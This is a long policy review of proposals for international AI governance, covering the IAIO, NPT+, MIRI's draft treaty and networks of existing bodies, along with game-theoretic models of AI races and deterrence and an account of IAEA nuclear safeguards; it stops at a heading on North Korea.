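*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries ("jurisdictions" in the proposal) whose laws and regulators meet them. It would leave companies to national regulators. The closest model is civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each government oversees its airlines, and other governments can ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

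In one version of the standards, a certified country would license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. FLOP are single steps of arithmetic, and their total measures the size of a training run. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company.

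National regulators would inspect the companies, and the IAIO would audit the regulators. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement mainly to protect secrets, since inspectors who test the most advanced models may learn how to build them. Countries without the means to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. But a major power would be inspecting its own companies, and the other members would have to rely on the IAIO's audit of its regulator.

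A country without certification would lose trade. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. This could give states a reason to punish violators. In the earlier example of ten states, punishing a violator left the punisher 1 point worse off. If refusing to punish meant losing a certification worth more than 1 point to the state, punishing would become the better choice.

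The same rule could make the regime collapse quickly. Suppose that each member loses 5 points a year by complying and gains 1 point for every 10 percent of world AI trade that the certified markets cover. At 80 percent coverage, a member comes out 3 points ahead each year. If a country with half of that trade leaves, coverage falls to 40 percent and the remaining members lose 1 point a year by staying. They would also have to stop importing AI products from the country that left. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade of departures, after which the agreement might survive only in its weaker form.

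A major power's main reason to stay is access to foreign customers, which matters less to a country with a large home market and its own chips. The proposal also covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI because private companies lead the field and arms control is slow. But a government could remove a project from the IAIO's reach by taking direct control of it, and would be most likely to do so with the projects other countries feared most.

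It is also hard to decide who should control the organisation. The permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly agree on aviation safety and on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, but their interests in AI regulation diverge. The proposal therefore leaves open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. It suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. A smaller group could also begin without the rest, which would put pressure on the others to settle, much as the threat of a Franco-German free-trade area put pressure on Britain.

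### Expertise, standards and access

Some of the proposed bodies could work without penalties. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions, two of which would mainly produce knowledge. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, somewhat as the European laboratory CERN provides facilities for particle physicists.

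States would have little reason to cheat under either the Commission or the Safety Project, but both could fail in other ways. Governments might put political pressure on the Commission's experts. The experts would also have less research to work from than the IPCC, which drew on 14,000 scientific papers for a recent assessment. Ho and colleagues found comparatively little research on the risks of advanced AI when they wrote. The Safety Project would depend on companies to let it study their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from laboratories where they could do more good.

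The third institution, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Without monitoring, it would be close to what the managerial view recommends. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, which the Paris climate agreement uses, to audits of national regulators or inspections of data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to be harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and very difficult across major geopolitical divides.

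The last, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that could not afford to build it. Membership could be a reward for joining a stricter regime, so that a country that broke the rules could lose access. That threat would work only if the Collaborative kept control of the technology. It could cut off a country that used a model through its servers, but a country with a copy of the weights would lose little by being expelled. Sharing weights could also spread dangerous capabilities.

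The reward would appeal more to countries that cannot build frontier models than to those that can. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a neutral coalition with capable AI of its own might benefit the leading powers by making it less dangerous to fall behind in a race. In the repeated game, this would lower the payoff from cheating unilaterally. But the coalition would have to keep up with the leading companies, which is expensive.

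### Restraining military powers

A government that sees AI as a source of military power may not give it up for better market access. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) ask which regimes might work in that case. They consider three regimes that states could choose, and a fourth outcome in which one state or company comes to dominate without any agreement.

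One option, called NPT+, is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), with added norms of use. A few major powers would keep the technology, prevent it from spreading and agree on how to use it. Other countries would get some of its economic benefits, for example by using models remotely without receiving the weights. Verification would rely mostly on tracking exports, which is less intrusive than inspections inside a country. Outsiders that tried to build the technology could lose supplies or security guarantees. The major powers would have good reason to stay because the regime would protect their lead.

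Emery-Xu and colleagues find more precedent for this option than for the others, but the precedents show how it can weaken. Companies want to sell to excluded countries, and governments overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict Western system of export controls.

NPT+ also does not stop its members from racing each other. If each developer has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within twenty years is about 87 percent with ten developers and still about 33 percent with two. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider NPT+ sufficient only if the incentive to take risks falls as the technology improves. This happened with nuclear weapons, because once a country could retaliate after any attack, more warheads added little to its security. Nobody knows whether it will happen with AI.

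The second option is verified limits that also bind the major powers. Governments could enforce them at home, or an international body could have the power to approve or refuse large training runs. Inspectors would have to discover a secret project early enough for other states to stop it:

time to discover + time to respond < time to breakout,

where breakout is the point at which the project changes the balance of power. If discovery takes five months, a response four and breakout twelve, the others have three months to spare. If better algorithms shorten breakout to eight months, the same inspections come too late.

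Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. States banned biological weapons when the major powers saw nuclear weapons as a superior alternative. They banned nuclear weapons in space when few people thought them useful there. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable. This is a serious warning, but it depends on judging how useful each weapon was, and a treaty can make a weapon look unpromising in hindsight by discouraging its development. A fairer test would use what military planners believed before the treaty, as in the British assessment of biological weapons that Emery-Xu and colleagues quote.

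The third option is an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced AI and deter others from competing. It revives the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, a failed American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control rather than rely on inspections alone to guard against nuclear rivalry. A monopoly could need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits, and a large enough technical lead might discourage competitors without force. But states would have to give up some sovereignty, and a major power might fear that a rival would take control of the organisation. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which of the three options is most feasible.

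### A treaty to stop superintelligence

A few groups have gone further and drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. It is meant to prevent anyone from building AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks until this can be done safely.

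Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the IAIO proposal would require a licence. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, had already exceeded the upper limit by a factor of four or five, so the ban would have covered existing practice as well as future systems.

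Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. An owner could therefore evade the lower limit fairly easily, but not the upper one.

Better algorithms would weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP could match one that had needed 10²⁴. They therefore also want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence. Monitoring researchers this way may be feasible because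 perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre.

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each could use its own intelligence to check on the other. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could extend to disrupting a project. The two powers could probably apply these measures to most other countries. If one of them broke the agreement, the other would be the injured party and the main enforcer. The agreement would then depend on the same threat of retaliation as any other deal between two rivals.

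A major power would stay in the agreement mainly because it feared the alternative. In the earlier game, keeping the agreement is worth 3 points a round and cheating alone is worth 5. If a successful cheat also has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which the government counts as a loss of 20 points, cheating is worth only 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5 points, and is no longer tempting. If the government puts the chance at 5 percent, cheating is worth 3.75 points and remains tempting. Two governments that disagree about the risk could therefore have different incentives under the same treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025, and they suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

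The agreement would have no fixed end date. Conditions for lifting it might include years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Members could easily disagree about whether they had met these conditions. As the end approached, each member would have a reason to prepare in secret for the race that might follow. This is the last-round problem again. A joint project could reduce that danger if members expected it to replace the race. Scher and colleagues recognise that a government might also abandon the agreement if it feared a secret project elsewhere was about to succeed.

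### One body or many

All these designs assume that states would agree to something new and fairly ambitious. States could instead build on organisations that already deal with AI, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International Telecommunication Union and the international standards bodies. Scholars use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject and have no hierarchy among them.

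In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared a central body with several separate institutions. A central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated work, but it could also be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide participation. Letting states choose among several institutions could help or harm, because they may pick the most lenient but can also avoid one that has stopped working. Cihon, Maas and Kemp favour a central body only if it is well designed and its subject is coherent, and they warn that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

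Two later papers express more doubt that states would accept a powerful regulator. Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), cite competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement about priorities as obstacles. They recommend strengthening existing institutions and the coordination among them. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), likewise expect several institutions with different tasks rather than one.

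These arguments explain why a network is easier to create, but the usual objection is that it lacks enforcement, since a standards body cannot close markets and an expert panel cannot inspect a data centre. This matters most for limits on AI, because enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results in the pooled treaty studies. A network can have penalties if governments attach them to a common standard, as they do in aviation. Trager and colleagues borrow this arrangement for the IAIO, so it is less centralised than its name suggests.

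A network's durability depends on whether its parts duplicate or complement each other. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 20 percent chance of failing over some period. If any one of them could do the whole job, the chance that all five fail is about 0.03 percent. If the regime needs all five, because one tracks chips, another inspects, a third judges violations and so on, it has only a 33 percent chance of continuing to work. Several overlapping expert panels could therefore be much more robust than a limit on training runs that depended on five separate organisations.

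### What regime theory contributes

Emery-Xu and colleagues draw explicitly on regime theory, using the distinction between coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas to decide who should enforce the rules. Professional bodies and shared standards may be enough for a coordination problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma states or international bodies have to supply rewards and penalties. Their conclusion that standards alone will not control AI development depends on their expectation that governments will compete for military and economic power.

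Duncan Snidal, who helped develop the rational-design conjectures, also co-wrote Ho and colleagues' paper, which makes a similar trade-off over membership, with smaller groups for urgent risks and broader ones where long-term consensus matters. The conjectures also imply that monitoring should be central when cheating is tempting and hard to detect. The IAIO would instead leave inspections of companies to national regulators. The risk of leaking secrets to a rival is a good reason to do so, but the original conjectures don't include it.

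Trager and colleagues cite the pooled treaty studies in support of trade penalties. The support is indirect, because the treaties that worked well governed trade and finance, whereas the IAIO would govern safety and use trade restrictions as a punishment. The finding about enforcement is more directly relevant, though it covered several kinds of penalties.

Tallberg and colleagues are more cautious in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They use theories of international institutions to set out a research agenda on how AI governance is developing, why it takes the forms it does, and what standards it should meet. They do not infer that any one design would last. None of these applications of theory tests whether states would obey an AI body, but they show which assumptions about states' interests each design depends on.

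### The designs compared

| Design | What it asks of states | Who checks | What a violator loses | Why a major power would stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | Meet minimum standards for civilian AI and restrict trade with uncertified countries | National regulators, audited by the IAIO | Access to members' markets and perhaps chips | Foreign customers and protection from unsafe AI abroad |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Support a shared assessment | Scientific review | Little or nothing | Low cost and influence over the assessment |
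| AI Safety Project | Provide money, computing power and access to models | Managers of the project | Probably a place in the research | Useful safety research |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Adopt standards and perhaps accept monitoring | Self-reports, audits or inspectors | Depends on the version; possibly trade or access to AI | Common rules and less risk from others |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Contribute resources and follow its security rules | The Collaborative | Continued access, unless it already has the weights | Weak incentive if it can build its own models |
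| NPT+ | Outsiders forgo the technology; members control exports and follow norms of use | Exporters and national intelligence | Supplies, benefits or security guarantees | The regime preserves its lead |
| Verified limits | Stay below a cap on development | Other states or an international inspectorate | Cooperation from others, who may disrupt the project | Confidence that rivals are also complying |
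| International monopoly | Give up independent work at the frontier | The monopoly and its members | Its share of the benefits, and it faces a stronger competitor | A share in control, if it trusts the organisation |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Stop large training runs and some research, and declare chips | Inspectors and national intelligence | Trade and, in the end, the project itself | Fear of superintelligence |
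| Network of existing bodies | Follow the rules of each body it joins | Varies by body | Usually little, unless governments add penalties | Low cost and freedom to choose among bodies |

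## Models of AI competition and the limits of reciprocity

Several of these designs, including MIRI's draft treaty, ultimately rely on the leading AI powers to punish each other, so they depend on the earlier condition for reciprocity, that a state's discount factor d must be at least (T − R) / (T − P). The threshold was 0.5 in the earlier example, where cheating alone was worth 5 points (T), mutual restraint 3 (R) and mutual cheating 1 (P). Nobody knows the real payoffs for AI, so the numbers below only illustrate how the condition works.

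### A bigger prize or a worse race

Suppose a government that cheats while its partner cooperates earns 20 points, because it gains a large military or economic lead. The threshold rises to 17/19, or 0.89, and to 0.97 if the partner needs four rounds to respond. A very patient government could still meet it.

But this assumes that retaliation pushes the cheat down to 1 point a round. If the cheat has built a lead that its partner cannot close, it may still get 3 points or more a round after the partner starts racing too. In that case it gains from the breach at first and loses nothing later, so it does better by cheating at any discount factor.

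Racing could also endanger both sides. If T is 5 and the risk of a shared disaster lowers P to −10, the threshold falls to 2/15 (about 0.13), and even an impatient government would keep the agreement. This works only if the threat to race is credible. If a state gets 0 by holding back while its rival races, and −10 by racing too, it would rather hold back, and the rival may count on that. The threat becomes credible if holding back alone is even worse than both sides racing, for example because the rival's project could cause the disaster by itself.

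In a third case, cheating alone is worth less than mutual restraint, say 2 points instead of 3, so neither state wants to cheat on a partner that keeps the agreement. But a state that expects its partner to race still gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back, so both may race out of mistrust. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. With these payoffs, a state will hold back if it thinks its partner is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Inspections that raised each state's confidence in the other's restraint from 40 to 60 percent could end the race without any penalties.

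### Racing at the expense of safety

Researchers use formal models to try to work out which of these cases AI resembles. Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds a powerful AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

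If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
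| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that learns it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners. This is compatible with Keohane's argument that better information helps states cooperate, because the teams in this model learn about each other's capabilities, not about whether anyone is keeping an agreement, and they have no agreement to keep.

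Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the danger of public information depends on how decisive the race is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the weaker state some chance, so that a state with a performance lead of k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

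where m measures decisiveness. More decisive races are more dangerous for most values of the other parameters. In their main example, publishing both states' capabilities lowers the risk if m is below about 6 and raises it above that. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning.

Their historical cases suggest that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force, and the United States built up its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have slowed that race. In contrast, the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik led Washington to speed up a space programme that it had not treated as urgent. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since the researchers chose them to show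 its effects.

Racers can also choose to wait until a technology is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gradually learn to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that is behind will cut corners if enmity is high and it still has a chance of winning, and the danger then falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

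Safer technology can make a disaster more likely in this model. In one example, if the risk of deploying the most powerful available version drops from just over 20 percent to just under 17 percent, both states start deploying it at every stage of the race. An AI body that shared safety research could therefore encourage states to deploy some systems they had held back out of fear. A related draft, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), finds that rivals can sometimes reduce the danger with a self-enforcing pact. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries.

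### Models of mutual restraint

Recent models deal more directly with whether rivals would agree to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where the benefit of winning safely is 1. W, the winner's advantage, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if losing safely is as good as winning.

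For two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory, their formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The states have an assurance problem for values between the two figures in each row. If their capabilities differ, the leader may also pause while the laggard races.

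Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't establish how much power a government would give up to avoid the risk. The model's "moratorium" is also less demanding than a treaty that stopped development altogether. One of two pausing states can still win safely under the moratorium, but neither could win under such a treaty, so the payoffs would be different.

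*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. The paper defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes a state less secure. This applies Grieco's concern about relative gains to AI. However, the definition leaves out the harm from an AI disaster, so the risk that a race ends in disaster for both states does not lower either state's security in the model.

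The speed of detection can determine whether a state gains by cheating, even if the prize and the danger stay the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) values mutual restraint at 1 and a disaster at 0, and considers the chance that the first state to cheat would win the resulting race. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. If others detect the breach quickly and the cheating state has only a 50 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.9, which is less than restraint. If slow detection raises that chance to 90 percent, cheating is worth 1.62.

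*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival companies that respond to each other continuously, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop its AI, up to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a slower speed, g, and a company that stays level with it is "pacing". Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any time. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

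If the rate of disaster is a constant, λ, whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the results depend on two boundaries:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is not stable.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, but a strategy of always racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the boundaries for λ are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the companies can keep to the pace by threatening to race forever after a breach. If they can hide new models until release, the threat works only if the delay in detecting a breach stays below a maximum. With a discount rate of 3, this maximum is about seven times as long at a λ of 0.9 as at 0.6. Below 0.5, even prompt detection does not help, and above 1, pacing can survive any delay. Monitoring therefore makes the most difference when the danger is intermediate.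 Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to track unreleased models.

But more transparency does not always help. Another model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that each company suspects its rival might never stop. When detection is very slow, both may race until disaster strikes. Somewhat faster detection can tempt each company to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, this waiting can undo an agreement to stop early, and detection must be even faster to restore it.

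### Deterrence by sabotage

If a state that cheats gains too large a lead for its rival to retaliate in kind, the rival could try to destroy that lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which outlines how the threat of sabotaging or destroying data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Such a threat would substitute for enforcement by an institution, because each government would watch its rival and could act without inspectors' permission or other members' votes.

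The threat of sabotage has to be much stronger if a lead is decisive. Suppose a state that cheats successfully gets 20 points in every later round, one that cheats and is sabotaged gets 1, and one that keeps the agreement gets 3. Sabotage deters cheating only if it has at least an 89 percent chance of success. If the lead is worth just 5 points a round, a 50 percent chance is enough.

Detection is an obvious difficulty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A government could overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Sabotage also needs a threshold, but AI capabilities can improve gradually, with no clear point at which a rival ought to act. The rival may look like the aggressor if it acts early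 but be too late if it waits. The two governments could agree on a list of forbidden projects, but that would mean negotiating the kind of rule that deterrence was supposed to replace.

Escalation is the most serious objection, because the target may not be able to tell a limited attack on a data centre from the start of a war. Rendall and colleagues do not discuss this proposal, but they warn that a hidden cyberattack could lead a government into a confrontation while it is unaware that its systems are compromised. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could also make states quicker to attack in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, still consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing, though they put more weight on cooperation.

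### Is a lead decisive?

The main disagreement behind these models is whether a lead in AI would be decisive and lasting or rivals would soon match it. A decisive lead would make cheating very rewarding, and retaliation would come too late. If rivals soon caught up, the cheater would gain little and would still have to compete in the race it started.

People who expect decisive leads mostly argue that AI will speed up AI research. Better systems would help build still better ones, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI engineers' reliance on coding agents, AI systems that write software, may be an early sign of it. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. At ten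 times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current rate. Some analysts fear that a state with such a lead could locate its rival's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence.

James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, argues, however, that states could thwart such attempts with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect espionage to erode any advantage. Sceptics also note that armies and companies need time to buy, produce and learn to use new inventions, however quickly AI produces the ideas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. Open-weight models already catch up with the leading closed models within months.

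The speed at which rivals have caught up is the only evidence here of how long actual AI leads have lasted, and it supports the view that rivals soon match the leader. But it comes from models that companies have released, so it is much weaker evidence about a system that a government or company keeps secret and uses to speed up its own research. Coding agents show that AI can contribute to research, but not that the gains build on each other fast enough to leave rivals behind. A decisive lead is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that AI can produce one.

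Governments will act on their beliefs about this, right or wrong. Rendall and colleagues quote the American president, Donald Trump, as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will treat cheating as worth 20 points even if the true figure is 5. An expert body could reduce the temptation to cheat by publishing good evidence that leads are short, but publishing evidence that leads last would increase it.

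### What the models leave out

None of these models includes an international body as a participant. At most, they represent what such a body might achieve as a shorter detection delay or a higher level of trust. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies can see how far safety research has progressed. In practice, developers and governments disagree about whether an AI model is safe, so one side could believe it was pacing while the other saw a breach.

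Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out, among other things, additional players, different beliefs about how much harm a disaster would do, and election cycles that reward short-term decisions. The race in their model also ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own, possibly less safe, system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is similarly limited because it assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of learning about safety, whereas governments and companies can decide how much to spend on safety research.

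Most of the models also leave out the bargaining that Fearon considered so important. Rivals that want to slow down still have to agree on where each of them stops, and a leader would want to keep its advantage while a laggard would want to catch up first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader that holds back waits for its rival to draw level before the two advance together, so a government that thought it was winning would have to give up its lead.

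## The record of the nuclear regime

The nuclear regime has had inspectors, a governing board and a member that withdrew, none of which appear in the race models. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check that countries receiving it did not use it for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its negotiators gave the inspection work to the IAEA, which already had a staff, a board and ten years of experience, rather than create a new inspectorate.

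### The bargain

The treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and can expect help with it. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

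Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no comparable way to check the promise to pursue disarmament in good faith, which has no deadline, figures or provision for inspection. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave up little, since none of them much wanted to give other countries nuclear weapons. The treaty was a deep commitment for countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden, which had the industry to build a bomb, but a shallow one for most other members.

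Many governments would want a bomb only if a neighbour were getting one, so for them the treaty addresses an assurance problem. But if a government wants a bomb whatever its neighbours do, the treaty's members need some way to punish it.

A member can leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, provided it gives the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice. It has to describe those events, but nobody has the power to reject its explanation.

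### How safeguards work

Safeguards start when a government declares its nuclear material and sends the IAEA the design of each facility, so that inspectors can work out where someone might remove material. Under the original rule, a government could wait to send the design of a new plant until about 180 days before the plant received material. Under a later version, it has to report as soon as it decides to build. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran dated 4 June, names Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and full safeguards that does not apply the later version.

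The next step is accounting. At each stocktake, the operator and the inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and then finds 108 kg is missing 2 kg. The cause could be theft, residue in the pipes or measurement error. If the error has a standard deviation of σ, inspectors who accept a 5 percent rate of false alarms have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss of about 3.3σ. If σ is 0.3 percent of the material handled between stocktakes, the smallest loss they could reliably notice would be about 8 kg at a plant that handles 800 kg and about 79 kg at one that handles 8,000 kg.

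Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. Cameras record movements in and out of storage areas. On each visit, inspectors count items, take samples and compare what they find with the operator's records.

To decide how much checking is enough, the IAEA uses a measure called a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a loss of that size, based on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. Uranium is useful for bombs only if it contains a high share of the isotope uranium-235, and raising that share is called enrichment.

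| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These figures give inspectors a target they can plan for, since nobody could prove that no material has ever gone missing. Inspectors can visit a store of plutonium monthly and a store of low-enriched uranium much less often. Critics consider the thresholds too high, because the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

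Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية* reports, in Arabic, on a briefing that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave to the Security Council in October 2026. Over the previous year, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and worked at more than 1,400 sites. About 250,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, each roughly enough for one bomb, were under safeguards, so ten bombs' worth would be only 0.004 percent of the total.

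If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the director general tells the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board decides when a failure amounts to non-compliance. The Board can also delay its report, and ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three times it did so after finding Iran in breach. The Council can then impose sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members, who are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, vetoes them.

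### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and found the declared material where it should have been. Other buildings on the site housed part of a secret weapons programme. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search almost anywhere, and they uncovered a large effort to enrich uranium by several methods. Before the war, inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had little power to find out whether it was complete.

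Iraq also tried to exploit the time between inspections. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash plan to take highly enriched fuel from its safeguarded reactors and build a single bomb before inspectors noticed. The war ended the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked, but with inspections six months apart, inspectors might have discovered the missing fuel too late.

The IAEA responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose whether to accept. Countries that accept it must report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries now apply it. The government with the most to hide has the strongest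 reason to refuse, but refusing also gives other governments a reason to suspect it.

### North Korea's breach and exit

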